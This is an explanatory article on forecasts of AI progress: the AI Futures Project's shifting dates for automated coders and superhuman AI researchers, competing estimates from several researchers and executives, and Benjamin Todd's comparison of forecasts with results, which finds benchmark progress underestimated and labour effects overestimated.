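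The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, had recently moved his median forecast for an intelligence explosion (the date by which he saw an even chance of one) from 2027 to 2028. The group's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

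Newspapers made the delay look bigger than it was. According to Longterm Wiki, the group complained that newspapers had compared its old modes with its new medians. The mode is the most likely year, and it usually comes before the median because a forecast can be decades too early but only a few years too late.

Then the dates came closer again. By spring, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group's dates became slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, after METR's assessment, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate the date:

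| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research | Late 2027 |
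| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since they rely on recent data about many of the same models. None allows separately for a missing breakthrough. The trends include past discoveries, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, so extending them assumes that discoveries of that size will continue and that AGI needs nothing much bigger. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives on schedule, it could look for whatever AGI still needs, and a missing breakthrough might then delay AGI by months instead of decades. But if good research judgement requires the breakthrough, the Superhuman AI Researcher would be late as well.

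People who think a new principle is necessary usually give longer and wider ranges. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person might take five to 20 years. On the transformer row, Alexander's formula gives a 36% chance of an advance within five years and 69% within 20, so their estimates are closer than one might expect. Others doubt only particular dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance. That date is now weeks away, and in October the most important research at Anthropic still depended on people.

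At the other extreme, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor OpenAI's Greg Brockman defined the term. Alexander's forecast is clearer because he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed the forecast, and one challenged him to bet on what would happen to employment.

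### Who has been wrong, and in which direction

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

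| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
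| AI solving a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on both tests were higher than most but still much too low. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains at the bottom of a scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step on a logarithmic curve as one from 10% to 20%. On the mathematics question, he gave only a 7% chance by December 2027. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

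Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true, the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its sample is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But its results fit a pattern in which people underestimate how quickly models will pass tests and overestimate how quickly they will replace workers.

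Todd's evidence covers one short period in which progress sped up, so nearly all the errors may have had the same cause. A slowdown would make the same cautious forecasters look accurate. The errors also provide almost no evidence about how long a breakthrough would take, because none of the forecasts Todd scored was about discovering a new method.
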